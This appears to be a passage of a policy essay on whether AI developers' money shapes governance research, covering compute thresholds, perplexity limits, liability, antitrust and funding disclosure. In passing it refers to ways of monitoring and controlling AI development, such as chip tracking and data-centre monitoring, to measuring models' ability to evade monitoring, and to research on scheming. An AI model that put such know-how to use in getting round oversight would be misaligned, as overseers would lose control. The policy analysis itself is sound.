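Philanthropic funders can also have ties to the industry. One of GovAI's main funders has been Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. A strict law could therefore have cost Moskovitz money, although the same is true of many people with large share portfolios.

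Sastry and colleagues argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because governments can detect large data centres, deny people access to chips and count operations, and because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Besides thresholds, the paper discusses a registry of AI chips, reports by cloud companies on their largest customers, physical limits on how many chips can work together, and hardware that would let outsiders block a dangerous training run. It also warns that such measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and it recommends leaving small-scale computing alone.

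The project proposed a device that would let someone else veto a training run, which would restrict OpenAI far more than anything in SB 53. If OpenAI's staff joined the project to steer it towards rules harmless to the company, they failed. Legislators adopted the project's threshold but almost none of its other proposals. A critic could say that developers can tolerate ambitious research as long as only its mildest part becomes law, but that would be an argument about lobbying rather than research funding.

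The number itself is better evidence of developers' influence. In July 2023 a paper by Anderljung and colleagues, some of them employees of AI developers, gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of where regulation might begin. President Biden's order used the same figure three months later, and CSIS traces the high thresholds in later American bills to that order. The figure may therefore have spread from the paper to the order, and then to the bills.

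It may also be a coincidence. By outside estimates, the largest models of 2023 had used somewhat over 10²⁵ operations, so anyone who wanted a round number just above them would have picked 10²⁶. The White House also had its own technical advisers.

Company money seems to explain only a small part of the success of compute thresholds. OpenAI paid some authors' salaries, but GovAI's donors were already paying others to work on the same subject. Legislators also had their own reasons to like a rule that can be stated in one sentence and exempts almost every business in their districts. Several developers even opposed laws that contained thresholds. Meta, Google and OpenAI did so in California, and the French developer Mistral lobbied in Europe against binding duties for general-purpose models. If these companies had got their way, the EU would have no threshold and California would have waited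 for Congress.

A stronger test would compare GovAI with researchers who have no link to AI developers or to philanthropists who own shares in AI companies. If those researchers recommend thresholds about as often as GovAI does, the funding hardly matters. University computer scientists are a suitable group to study, although many of them depend on developers for computing power.

### What training compute leaves out

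The best-known critique came from Sara Hooker, then head of research at the Canadian developer Cohere. In her July 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds in force were likely to fail.

Much of her evidence concerns small models that overtook large ones. Falcon 180B, which a research institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the formula, this took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Within a year, Meta's Llama 3 8B was outperforming it after about a fifth as much computation, so a threshold set between the two would have covered Falcon 180B and missed the better model.

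Hooker recommended thresholds that change over time, for instance by covering the top few per cent of each year's models, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. It is hard to see how this advice serves her employer, Cohere, which builds models for businesses and has generally trained smaller ones than OpenAI or Google. A high fixed threshold would probably have exempted Cohere, whereas a risk index might have covered it. But a company that opposes a law can benefit from any argument that weakens the case for it. Hooker's employment is a reason to check her examples, which hold up.

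A stronger example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released five months later. It used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those 37 billion. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, yet the model was competitive with the leading American chatbots of the time.

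Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* examines several ways to do this, including fine-tuning an existing model, reusing its parts and spending more computation on each answer. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. It doesn't count the computation the model later uses to answer questions.

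Counting that computation would hardly help, because it would add little to a model's total. A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to write one token. Suppose a user has it attempt a hard problem 1,000 times, writing 100,000 tokens each time, and keeps the best attempt. The user may get a much better answer, but the attempts take only 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of 10²⁶.

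### Most Claude models fall below the American line

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations. He also wrote that public estimates had typically been too high.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, states that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Anthropic could therefore remain a covered developer under SB 53 because of one or two large models, while most of its releases would not count as frontier models. The law would not require it to publish a safety report with each of those releases, though it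 could choose to.

This considerably weakens the case for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers meant that threshold to identify the most capable models, but many of them now fall below it. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, although he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. As algorithms improve, more capable models fall below any fixed threshold. If the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026, just above the EU's threshold.

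Kaplan's figures also count against the claim that outsiders can verify compute. Outsiders can do so with records from cloud companies and data centres, but the people who made public estimates had none, and they were wrong about one of the most closely watched companies in the world. A regulator without a right to see those records would probably have made the same mistake.

Compute still limits what a developer can build. Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's largest models needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that techniques discovered since would cut this to about 10²⁶. If that guess, which rests on indirect evidence, is right, copying the model would still require a very large data centre. The worry in the LessWrong discussion was that international agreements to limit AI would rely on monitoring large data centres, and would get harder to enforce as smaller, unmonitored ones become sufficient.

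### Whom a threshold helps

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations does little to keep rivals out. At the prices above, a company would have to spend about $140 million on one training run before the rules applied to it. They would not have applied to an efficient challenger such as DeepSeek.

A well-funded startup, however, could afford the $14 million it costs to cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. In October 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected to the same number in Anthropic's draft bill. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas were reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The word "eventually" is fair, because crossing 10²⁵ will cost $3.5 million in four years if the price of computation halves every two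 years.

Sacks's complaint fits Stigler's theory, in which established companies welcome rules that burden newcomers more. But Kaplan's figures suggest an innocent explanation. Anthropic knew in October that a threshold of 10²⁶ would exempt most of its own recent models, so a bill meant to cover them needed a lower threshold. The lower threshold made the draft stricter for Anthropic as well as for startups. Anthropic could show that it isn't trying to burden smaller rivals by adding a revenue test to the revised bill, which would exempt most startups while still covering its own models.

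The 10²⁶ threshold is now convenient for developers in the second sense, because it is too weak to constrain anyone. It probably wasn't when they first argued about it. In 2023 the next generation of models was widely expected to cross it, and the developers who opposed SB 1047 clearly expected the bill to apply to them. The threshold became convenient as training became more efficient, without any need for lobbying. Developers who resist lowering it now will be easier to criticise.

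The third kind of convenience, in which the remedy falls to someone else, applies least, because a threshold puts the duties on the company that trains the model, where critics usually want them. A threshold does encourage people to associate danger with size, and a small model that unfairly rejects job applicants will never cross one. Lawmakers can regulate such uses separately, as the EU does in the same Act, so they leave those harms out only if they treat the threshold as the whole of AI policy.

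### Rules based on the company

A law can set a threshold for the developer, such as revenue, instead of one for the model, and American lawmakers have increasingly used both. According to an analysis prepared for the California State Assembly, a committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53, alongside the compute test, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. To address opponents' concerns, legislators later raised the figure to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a later Assembly analysis.

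This is one of the clearest records of how industry narrowed an AI law, and research funding played no visible part. Trade associations objected, and legislators changed the text. Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, not the largest developers, had the most to gain from the higher figure.

Legislators knew they were leaving a gap. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may in future pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

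A revenue test would also treat some highly valued AI developers as small businesses. In 2025 the startup Safe Superintelligence raised money at a valuation of $32 billion before it had sold anything. Research spending would be a better guide, and Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a rule of that kind in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, one of the think tanks that Google funds. The proposal would certainly cover Google, which spends more on AI than almost any other company.

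A proposed California ballot initiative combines several tests. The California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* lists a valuation above $10 billion, over $1 billion raised for AI, over $500 million a year in AI research spending or in AI revenue, training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and more than 500 AI staff. Safe Superintelligence would meet at least the first two. The California Legislative Analyst's Office explains that a company would also need to control a system above a capability threshold, which a new seven-member commission would define. Several tests are harder to evade than a single one, but a company near several of the thresholds would need legal advice to determine whether the law applied.

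SB 1047 measured spending on individual models. For a fine-tuned model, it set both a compute threshold and a cost threshold of $10 million at average cloud prices, and it let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. A cost threshold has the opposite weakness to a compute threshold, because as chips get cheaper, a developer can do more training for the same money and stay exempt.

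In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would set different requirements for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In November, Representative Lori Trahan released an updated version that adds a category of catastrophic risk from self-improving AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

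California may drop exemptions for some purposes. In November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards for every AI company, independent testing, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. Applying standards to every company would answer Newsom's earlier objection that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, but it would also bring back the problem of fixed costs unless the standards were lighter for small companies. Gillian Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the report, so her work with OpenAI's staff on computing power evidently didn't stop her from helping with much stricter proposals.

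### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed measuring what training achieves instead of what goes into it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's own figures to start the comparison.

If a model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Averaging this over a long text gives the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average:

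perplexity = *e*^(average loss)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Better algorithms improve perplexity, so it would reflect gains that a compute threshold misses. A commenter from METR, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred perplexity to compute alone for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

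A week after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They backed perplexity as the measure. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

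Kaplan's post was a reply to Pachocki. He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three problems with using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists them:

1. Loss doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning.
2. A developer can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test.
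3. A limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models support his first objection. The last column gives their scores on an index of general capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

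GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of the others but scores 12 points lower than o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, and a developer that missed one target could point to the others.

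OpenAI gave competitors useful information by publishing its figures, which is some evidence that it is serious about the proposal. But the proposal is currently a voluntary framework for the whole industry. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. To use perplexity in a binding limit, a legislature would need a regulator to run the same test inside every company before release, on text the developers had never seen. Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside AI companies would give a regulator that kind of access, whereas a regulator could enforce a compute threshold with only the data centre's records.

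## Research on liability, competition and binding limits

Laws that use the same compute threshold to decide which models they cover can still differ in how much they require of developers. A legislature could impose demanding rules, such as making developers pay for all the harm their models cause, barring cloud companies from owning models, or banning certain systems. Scholars write about all of these measures, although critics say developers' money has pushed such research aside. Some of these scholars also work on the policies that critics say developers prefer.

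### Who pays when AI causes harm

Under American tort law, which lets people sue for injuries, someone harmed by an AI system would usually have to prove that the developer was careless. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that this rule is inadequate for the worst risks. His summary of the paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, gives two reasons. First, a victim would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the model doesn't count as one. Second, a big enough disaster would bankrupt the developer and exceed any insurance coverage, so the developer wouldn't pay most of the cost.

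Weil's answer to the first problem is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply this to unusually dangerous activities. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. A court could put the training of unpredictable AI systems in the same category, or a state legislature could do it by statute.

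His proposal for the second problem is a new use of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Suppose that each year a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $100 million and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 million a year from the accident and $100 million a year from the catastrophe. No company could pay $10 trillion, so ordinary damages give the developer little reason to worry about the larger risk. Weil would have courts charge the developer for that risk when the smaller accident happens. The accident happens once in 100 years on average, so the court would add 100 years of the catastrophe's expected harm, or $10 billion, to the $100 million in compensation.

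That is about 10,000 times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53, so developers might prefer that nobody took up the idea. The idea would also require a big change in the law, because courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on a disaster that hasn't happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

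He would also have legislatures require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could train or release a model only if an insurer would cover it at an affordable price, which would give insurers something close to the power to license models.

The scheme relies on small accidents coming before large ones. When readers of his summary raised this, Weil agreed that the scheme would work badly if developers expected few small accidents. He also accepted that a developer might learn to prevent them without making a catastrophe less likely, so he would award large punitive damages only where the same precautions reduce both risks.

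Some who want strict rules for AI give liability less weight. In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that it should mostly fill gaps until government agencies regulate. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the core problem that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Van der Merwe and his co-authors ranked liability behind government regulation, not behind voluntary frameworks. This weakens one possible objection, that Anderljung works at GovAI and that ranking liability second is convenient for developers.

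### Market power in chips, cloud computing and models

Competition researchers study whether a few companies control things that everyone else in the industry needs. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In 2024, for example, ChatGPT used OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, using chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. Few companies compete in the lower layers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, and Google also builds its own models.

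A company that owns both a cloud and a model can charge rival developers more for computing power, or give them worse service. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that lawsuits after the fact would stop this, so they want rules that prevent it, most of them borrowed from older industries:

- **Separation.** A law of 1906 stopped American railways from carrying most goods in which they had a financial stake. A similar law for AI could stop cloud companies from owning models.
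- **Equal access.** Cloud companies would have to serve every customer on the same terms at published prices. The same rule could apply to chips and to the models themselves.
- **Interoperability.** Telephone companies have to connect one another's calls and let customers keep their numbers. Cloud companies could have to make it as easy to switch.

They think separation is the easiest of these to enforce, because a regulator can more easily see whether a company owns a business than whether it treats its rivals fairly.

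These rules would affect developers very differently. Separation would force Google to give up either its cloud business or its models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from the big cloud companies, so equal prices might help them. But they could also lose the right to choose who builds on their models. Funding research on cloud competition is therefore much less convenient for Google than for Anthropic.

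The model layer now looks more open to new companies than it did in 2024. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, describes DeepSeek as a small company that matched or beat the American leaders with a fraction of their resources. That weakens the claim that nobody new can enter the market, but it has less bearing on the argument about chips and cloud computing, which a new developer still needs. Narechania and Sitaraman had also warned that free models wouldn't solve the problem, because companies that control the lower layers can take other people's work and sell it. Amazon, for example, built a paid database service from the open-source database MongoDB.

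### Licences, bans and moratoria

Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 paper discussed licences for frontier models. Others want to stop development of the most advanced systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building it. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Training DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal. Governments would track AI chips to enforce the limit and would outlaw research that brought superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing AI systems.

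A treaty like this would cost developers far more than any state law passed so far, because it would end the business of building better models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it, and that new training methods could make the limits less effective. If Jared Kaplan is right that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability, the problem of new training methods has since got worse.

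The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group in New York, wants campaigners to fight the construction of data centres, and points to the Netherlands and Chile, where local opposition led to pauses. In Indiana, the Citizens Action Coalition has called for a moratorium on the largest new data centres. AI Now objects to data centres because of pollution, water use, energy bills and tax breaks, and it regards warnings about human extinction as a distraction from people's material problems. Its supporters and MIRI's would agree that developers should build less, but on little else.

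### What companies and universities publish

If developers avoid research that could hurt them, their papers should show it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly from the OpenAlex database, and added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, with help from a language model. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit in proportion to its share of the authors.

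On that basis, 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' were about safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on testing models and training them to behave well, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues then searched all the papers for words connected with risks that appear once people are using a product. They found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, and concluded that companies "severely neglect" these risks.

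The categories vary a lot, which the totals don't show. The table lists the papers in each category and their share of all generative AI papers from companies or universities.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
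| Disclosure, audits and standards | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole difference between companies and universities. Without them, the companies' share is about 3.5% and the universities' about 3.2%. Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, although false answers are among the faults most likely to get them sued. So the table shows that hardly anyone published on these risks. It doesn't show that companies avoided subjects that universities took up.

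The keyword search is also crude. It counted a paper under medicine if the title or abstract mentioned hospitals or clinicians, whether or not the paper was about anything going wrong. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were also classified as safety and reliability research. The study doesn't count liability, competition or licensing separately, and all three would fall into a broad category for policy and governance. It also sorts papers by the authors' employers, not by who funded the work.

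A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a 2026 post on the same question, wrote that developers rarely publish research that makes their most advanced models more capable, but many publish commercially useful safety work. If so, the 16% probably overstates how much of the companies' research is about safety.

Strauss and colleagues published a revised version in a journal in 2026, using the same sample. Two newer studies use different samples. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents for seven model families and the proceedings of leading AI conferences for work on deskilling (losing abilities by relying on AI) and addiction. Both are risks of normal use, and a developer could lose customers if people took them seriously. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, ten dealt with users' thinking or mental health. Across all the years they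 searched, they found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers, which Silva defined narrowly as work on highly capable systems, rose from 34 a year to 1,282. Papers on ethics, including discrimination and privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213, outpacing the conferences, which roughly tripled in size. Silva sees safety as overshadowing ethics, and at the general AI conferences safety papers outnumbered ethics papers by 1,255 to 836 in 2025. Safety research may have taken attention away from ethics, but it didn't reduce the amount of ethics research.

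### Who funds research that developers might dislike

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth is one of the few funders that have specifically asked for research on competition in AI. Its 2024 call invited economists and others to study who has market power at each layer of the industry, what keeps new companies out, and what can be learned from the financial ties between companies. It offered $25,000 to $80,000 for up to two years, which is about what the average winner of OpenAI's policy grants received in cash but far below the $1 million minimum for Anthropic's fund.

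The Center has its own aim, which is growth that benefits most people, and it preferred applicants who were willing to work with policymakers. Its call covered only workers and market structure, so a lawyer studying liability for harm was as unlikely to get funding there as at Anthropic. The Center was also unlikely to fund anyone who hadn't started arranging access to data. That wouldn't hinder a study based on public company accounts, but a study of what Microsoft charges rival developers for computing power might need Microsoft's agreement.

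Foundations have promised much larger sums. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, formed a coalition called Humanity AI and committed $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That is slightly more than the roughly $485 million that Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Google have committed to the programmes described earlier, but it covers more subjects, including schools and the arts. The foundations will spend much of it through their existing programmes. By May 2026 the coalition had announced just over $18 million from its shared fund, with $8 million for 12 organisations and $10 million for an open call, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

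The coalition openly wants to change who has power over AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) described its aim as loosening developers' grip on the technology, and the Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* calls for the communities most affected by AI to have the greatest say. Yet the coalition's five priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security, and do not include liability or competition. Research on either could still qualify, since the coalition wants to hold developers to high standards and protect artists' ownership of their work. But such research could also have qualified as "governance" in Google's programme, so a fair critic would count the omission in both cases.

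The grants also do not divide neatly between industry and its opponents. AI Now got $2 million from MacArthur, but for its work on national security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. Brookings, which has also taken money from Google, got the same amount from MacArthur. Humanity AI gave $500,000 to the Partnership on AI, which DeepMind and its commercial rivals founded.

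Funding from foundations can have a selection effect too. Strauss and colleagues disclose support from the Omidyar Network, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Omidyar belongs to a coalition that wants to reduce developers' influence, and the paper's summary emphasises the companies' neglect, although its table shows universities doing little better. Strauss and colleagues may have applied for the money because they already held this view, so the emphasis doesn't show that Omidyar influenced the wording. Critics say the same selection happens with developers' grants. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which gave away $73.5 million in 2024, is much more enthusiastic about technology than Omidyar and calls it a catalyst for growth.

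Developers' money can also reach researchers indirectly. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024), which was supported by the Mozilla Foundation, sets out how governments could use competition policy against the largest technology companies. For years most of Mozilla's income has come from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in the Firefox browser. Google was paying for search traffic, so this hardly counts as a research grant. Mozilla backed a report against Google's interests despite depending on this income, though it had its own reason to do so, since it competes with Google in browsers. MIRI's donors include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led a large early investment in Anthropic. A treaty that banned frontier training would presumably wipe out much of that investment's value.

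### Did developers' money displace this research?

To show that developers' funding displaces research on liability, competition or binding limits, a critic has to show that more of that research would have been done if developers had not paid for other work. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published grant agendas contain nothing directly on these three subjects, but that gap isn't enough evidence, because other funders might cover them or they might never have attracted many researchers.

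Liability looks the least neglected of these topics. In 2024 Narechania and Sitaraman listed it among the AI problems that scholars had already covered, citing an article from 2014. The Institute for Law & AI, where Weil is a non-resident fellow, has a standing programme on liability and insurance law, according to its research page. Weil also regularly advises legislators, as Harvard College (2026) noted when he spoke there.

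Competition is a better candidate. Narechania and Sitaraman wrote that there had been "little discussion of AI's market structure" and could cite only a handful of earlier works. But Google didn't start its think-tank fund until September 2023, so research on the subject was probably scarce before most of the developers' policy money arrived. That money can't have shrunk a large body of work, but it may have kept the research from growing, as in the example of the newcomers who choose whatever the field already publishes.

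Researchers also choose subjects they can study easily. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, and that nearly three-quarters were about how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave. A graduate student can do all of this with a model and a benchmark. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, scheming, or controlling a model that might resist. Developers emphasise these risks in their safety frameworks, so there should have been many more such papers if conference research simply followed developers' stated concerns. Developers still have some influence, because they supply many of the models and credits that make the more common research easy.

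Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why researchers neglect deskilling and addiction: industry has captured academic research, companies put legal compliance first, they follow commercial incentives, some harms are hard to detect, and academics prefer problems they can solve quickly. They admit that the list rests largely on their own perception, and their counts can't separate one reason from another. In their review *Implementing AI Governance*, Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues (2026) found the emphasis on what happens before release in the academic literature on how organisations govern AI, which suggests that it isn't peculiar to companies. Reports from outside academia focused more on what happens after release.

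Developers publish some findings that embarrass them. Strauss and colleagues list several, including Anthropic research showing that models often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user to a better one, probably because human raters do too. Google DeepMind's researchers tested a model for several dangerous abilities and rated persuasion the most worrying. But a developer can promise to fix such flaws, and finding them makes its safety team look competent. Recommending that the developer pay for the harm these flaws cause would be a greater sacrifice.

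Examples of that kind are rarer. They include the licensing paper with OpenAI and DeepMind co-authors, and the Carnegie Endowment's proposal to regulate companies by their research spending, which would cover Google, one of Carnegie's funders. Neither concerns liability or competition law. They show that researchers can reach conclusions unwelcome to a developer that funds them, but nobody has counted how often this happens, or how many researchers decided not to try.

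A proper test would start by listing papers, law review articles and think-tank reports on AI policy from about 2015 onwards, sorted by subject and funder. Acknowledgements alone would miss many funders, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues found when they checked editors' CVs. The test would then compare institutes that took developers' money with similar ones that didn't.

Suppose the institutes that Google funded published 50 reports on AI in the two years before their grants, ten of them on liability or competition. In the next two years they published 100, 12 of them on those subjects. The share fell from 20% to 12%, but the number rose, so work on those subjects was not crowded out in absolute terms. If the share at unfunded institutes fell from 20% to 17% over the same period, Google's money might explain five points of the eight-point drop.

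Even that could mislead, because the institutes that applied may already have been losing interest in liability. The best comparison is with applicants that narrowly missed a grant. OpenAI has the records to make it, since it turned down most applicants to its 2026 call. If it shared its rankings with outside researchers, they could compare what the two groups publish over the next few years.

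## Disclosure, independent control and other safeguards

If OpenAI released its records of rejected applications, outsiders could measure how its funding affects research, but OpenAI would still control the money. Other remedies go further, and each fixes a different problem.

| Remedy | Problem it can fix | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of funding | Readers don't know who paid for a report | The funder's choice of questions |
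| A guaranteed right to publish | A company can hold back results it dislikes | The funder's choice of questions and people |
| An independent board | The company chooses the questions and the researchers | The company's control of its data |
| Data access required by law | Researchers need the company's permission | Who pays for the work |
| Public or pooled money | Researchers depend on one company for their next grant | The company's control of its data |

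A think tank can disclose a grant from Google and still write only about the subjects Google chose. An unlimited right to publish also doesn't give an economist access to records that Anthropic won't share.

### Telling readers who paid

The American Economic Association adopted unusually detailed disclosure rules in 2012, after the documentary *Inside Job* criticised economists who wrote about finance while taking money from financial companies. Authors who submit a paper to the association's journals must name any interested party that has given them $10,000 or more in the past three years. They must also disclose support in kind, such as access to data, and whether anyone had the right to review the paper before it circulated.

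The association's rules would therefore require an economist in OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange to report the $25,000 grant, the usage data and OpenAI's review. But the rules wouldn't apply if the economist published the same findings in a think-tank report.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has asked authors since 2020 to disclose who funded their work and any related financial interests. The disclosure goes in the final version of the paper, so reviewers don't see it when they decide whether to accept the paper. Such rules also depend on authors following them, and Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues found many undisclosed ties in social media research.

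Readers may not make good use of a disclosure either. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A legislative aide who can compare several reports might do better, but only if some of those reports come from people with other funders.

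### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition

A 2026 dispute in California shows what can happen when a funder leaves its name out. After Governor Newsom vetoed a bill to protect children who use AI chatbots, the advocacy group Common Sense Media responded with a ballot initiative, and OpenAI introduced a competing one. In January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would require companies to check users' ages and would ban targeted advertising (Axios, *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*, 2026). OpenAI's support was therefore public from the start.

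OpenAI's role in the campaign that followed was much less visible. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition* (Zukas, 2026) summarises a San Francisco Standard investigation. Three OpenAI lawyers formed a political action committee on 8 January, and OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the act. In February, emails to child-safety groups described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer, where the law required it. By March the committee had become the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition and was asking groups to endorse a list of principles instead of the ballot measure. The March emails did not name OpenAI even in small print, and neither did the coalition's homepage or membership page.

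The coalition listed 14 member organisations when it launched on 17 March. Two resigned after learning about OpenAI's involvement, and a third didn't know about it until the Standard called. Josh Golin, who runs the non-profit Fairplay, found out beforehand and declined to join.

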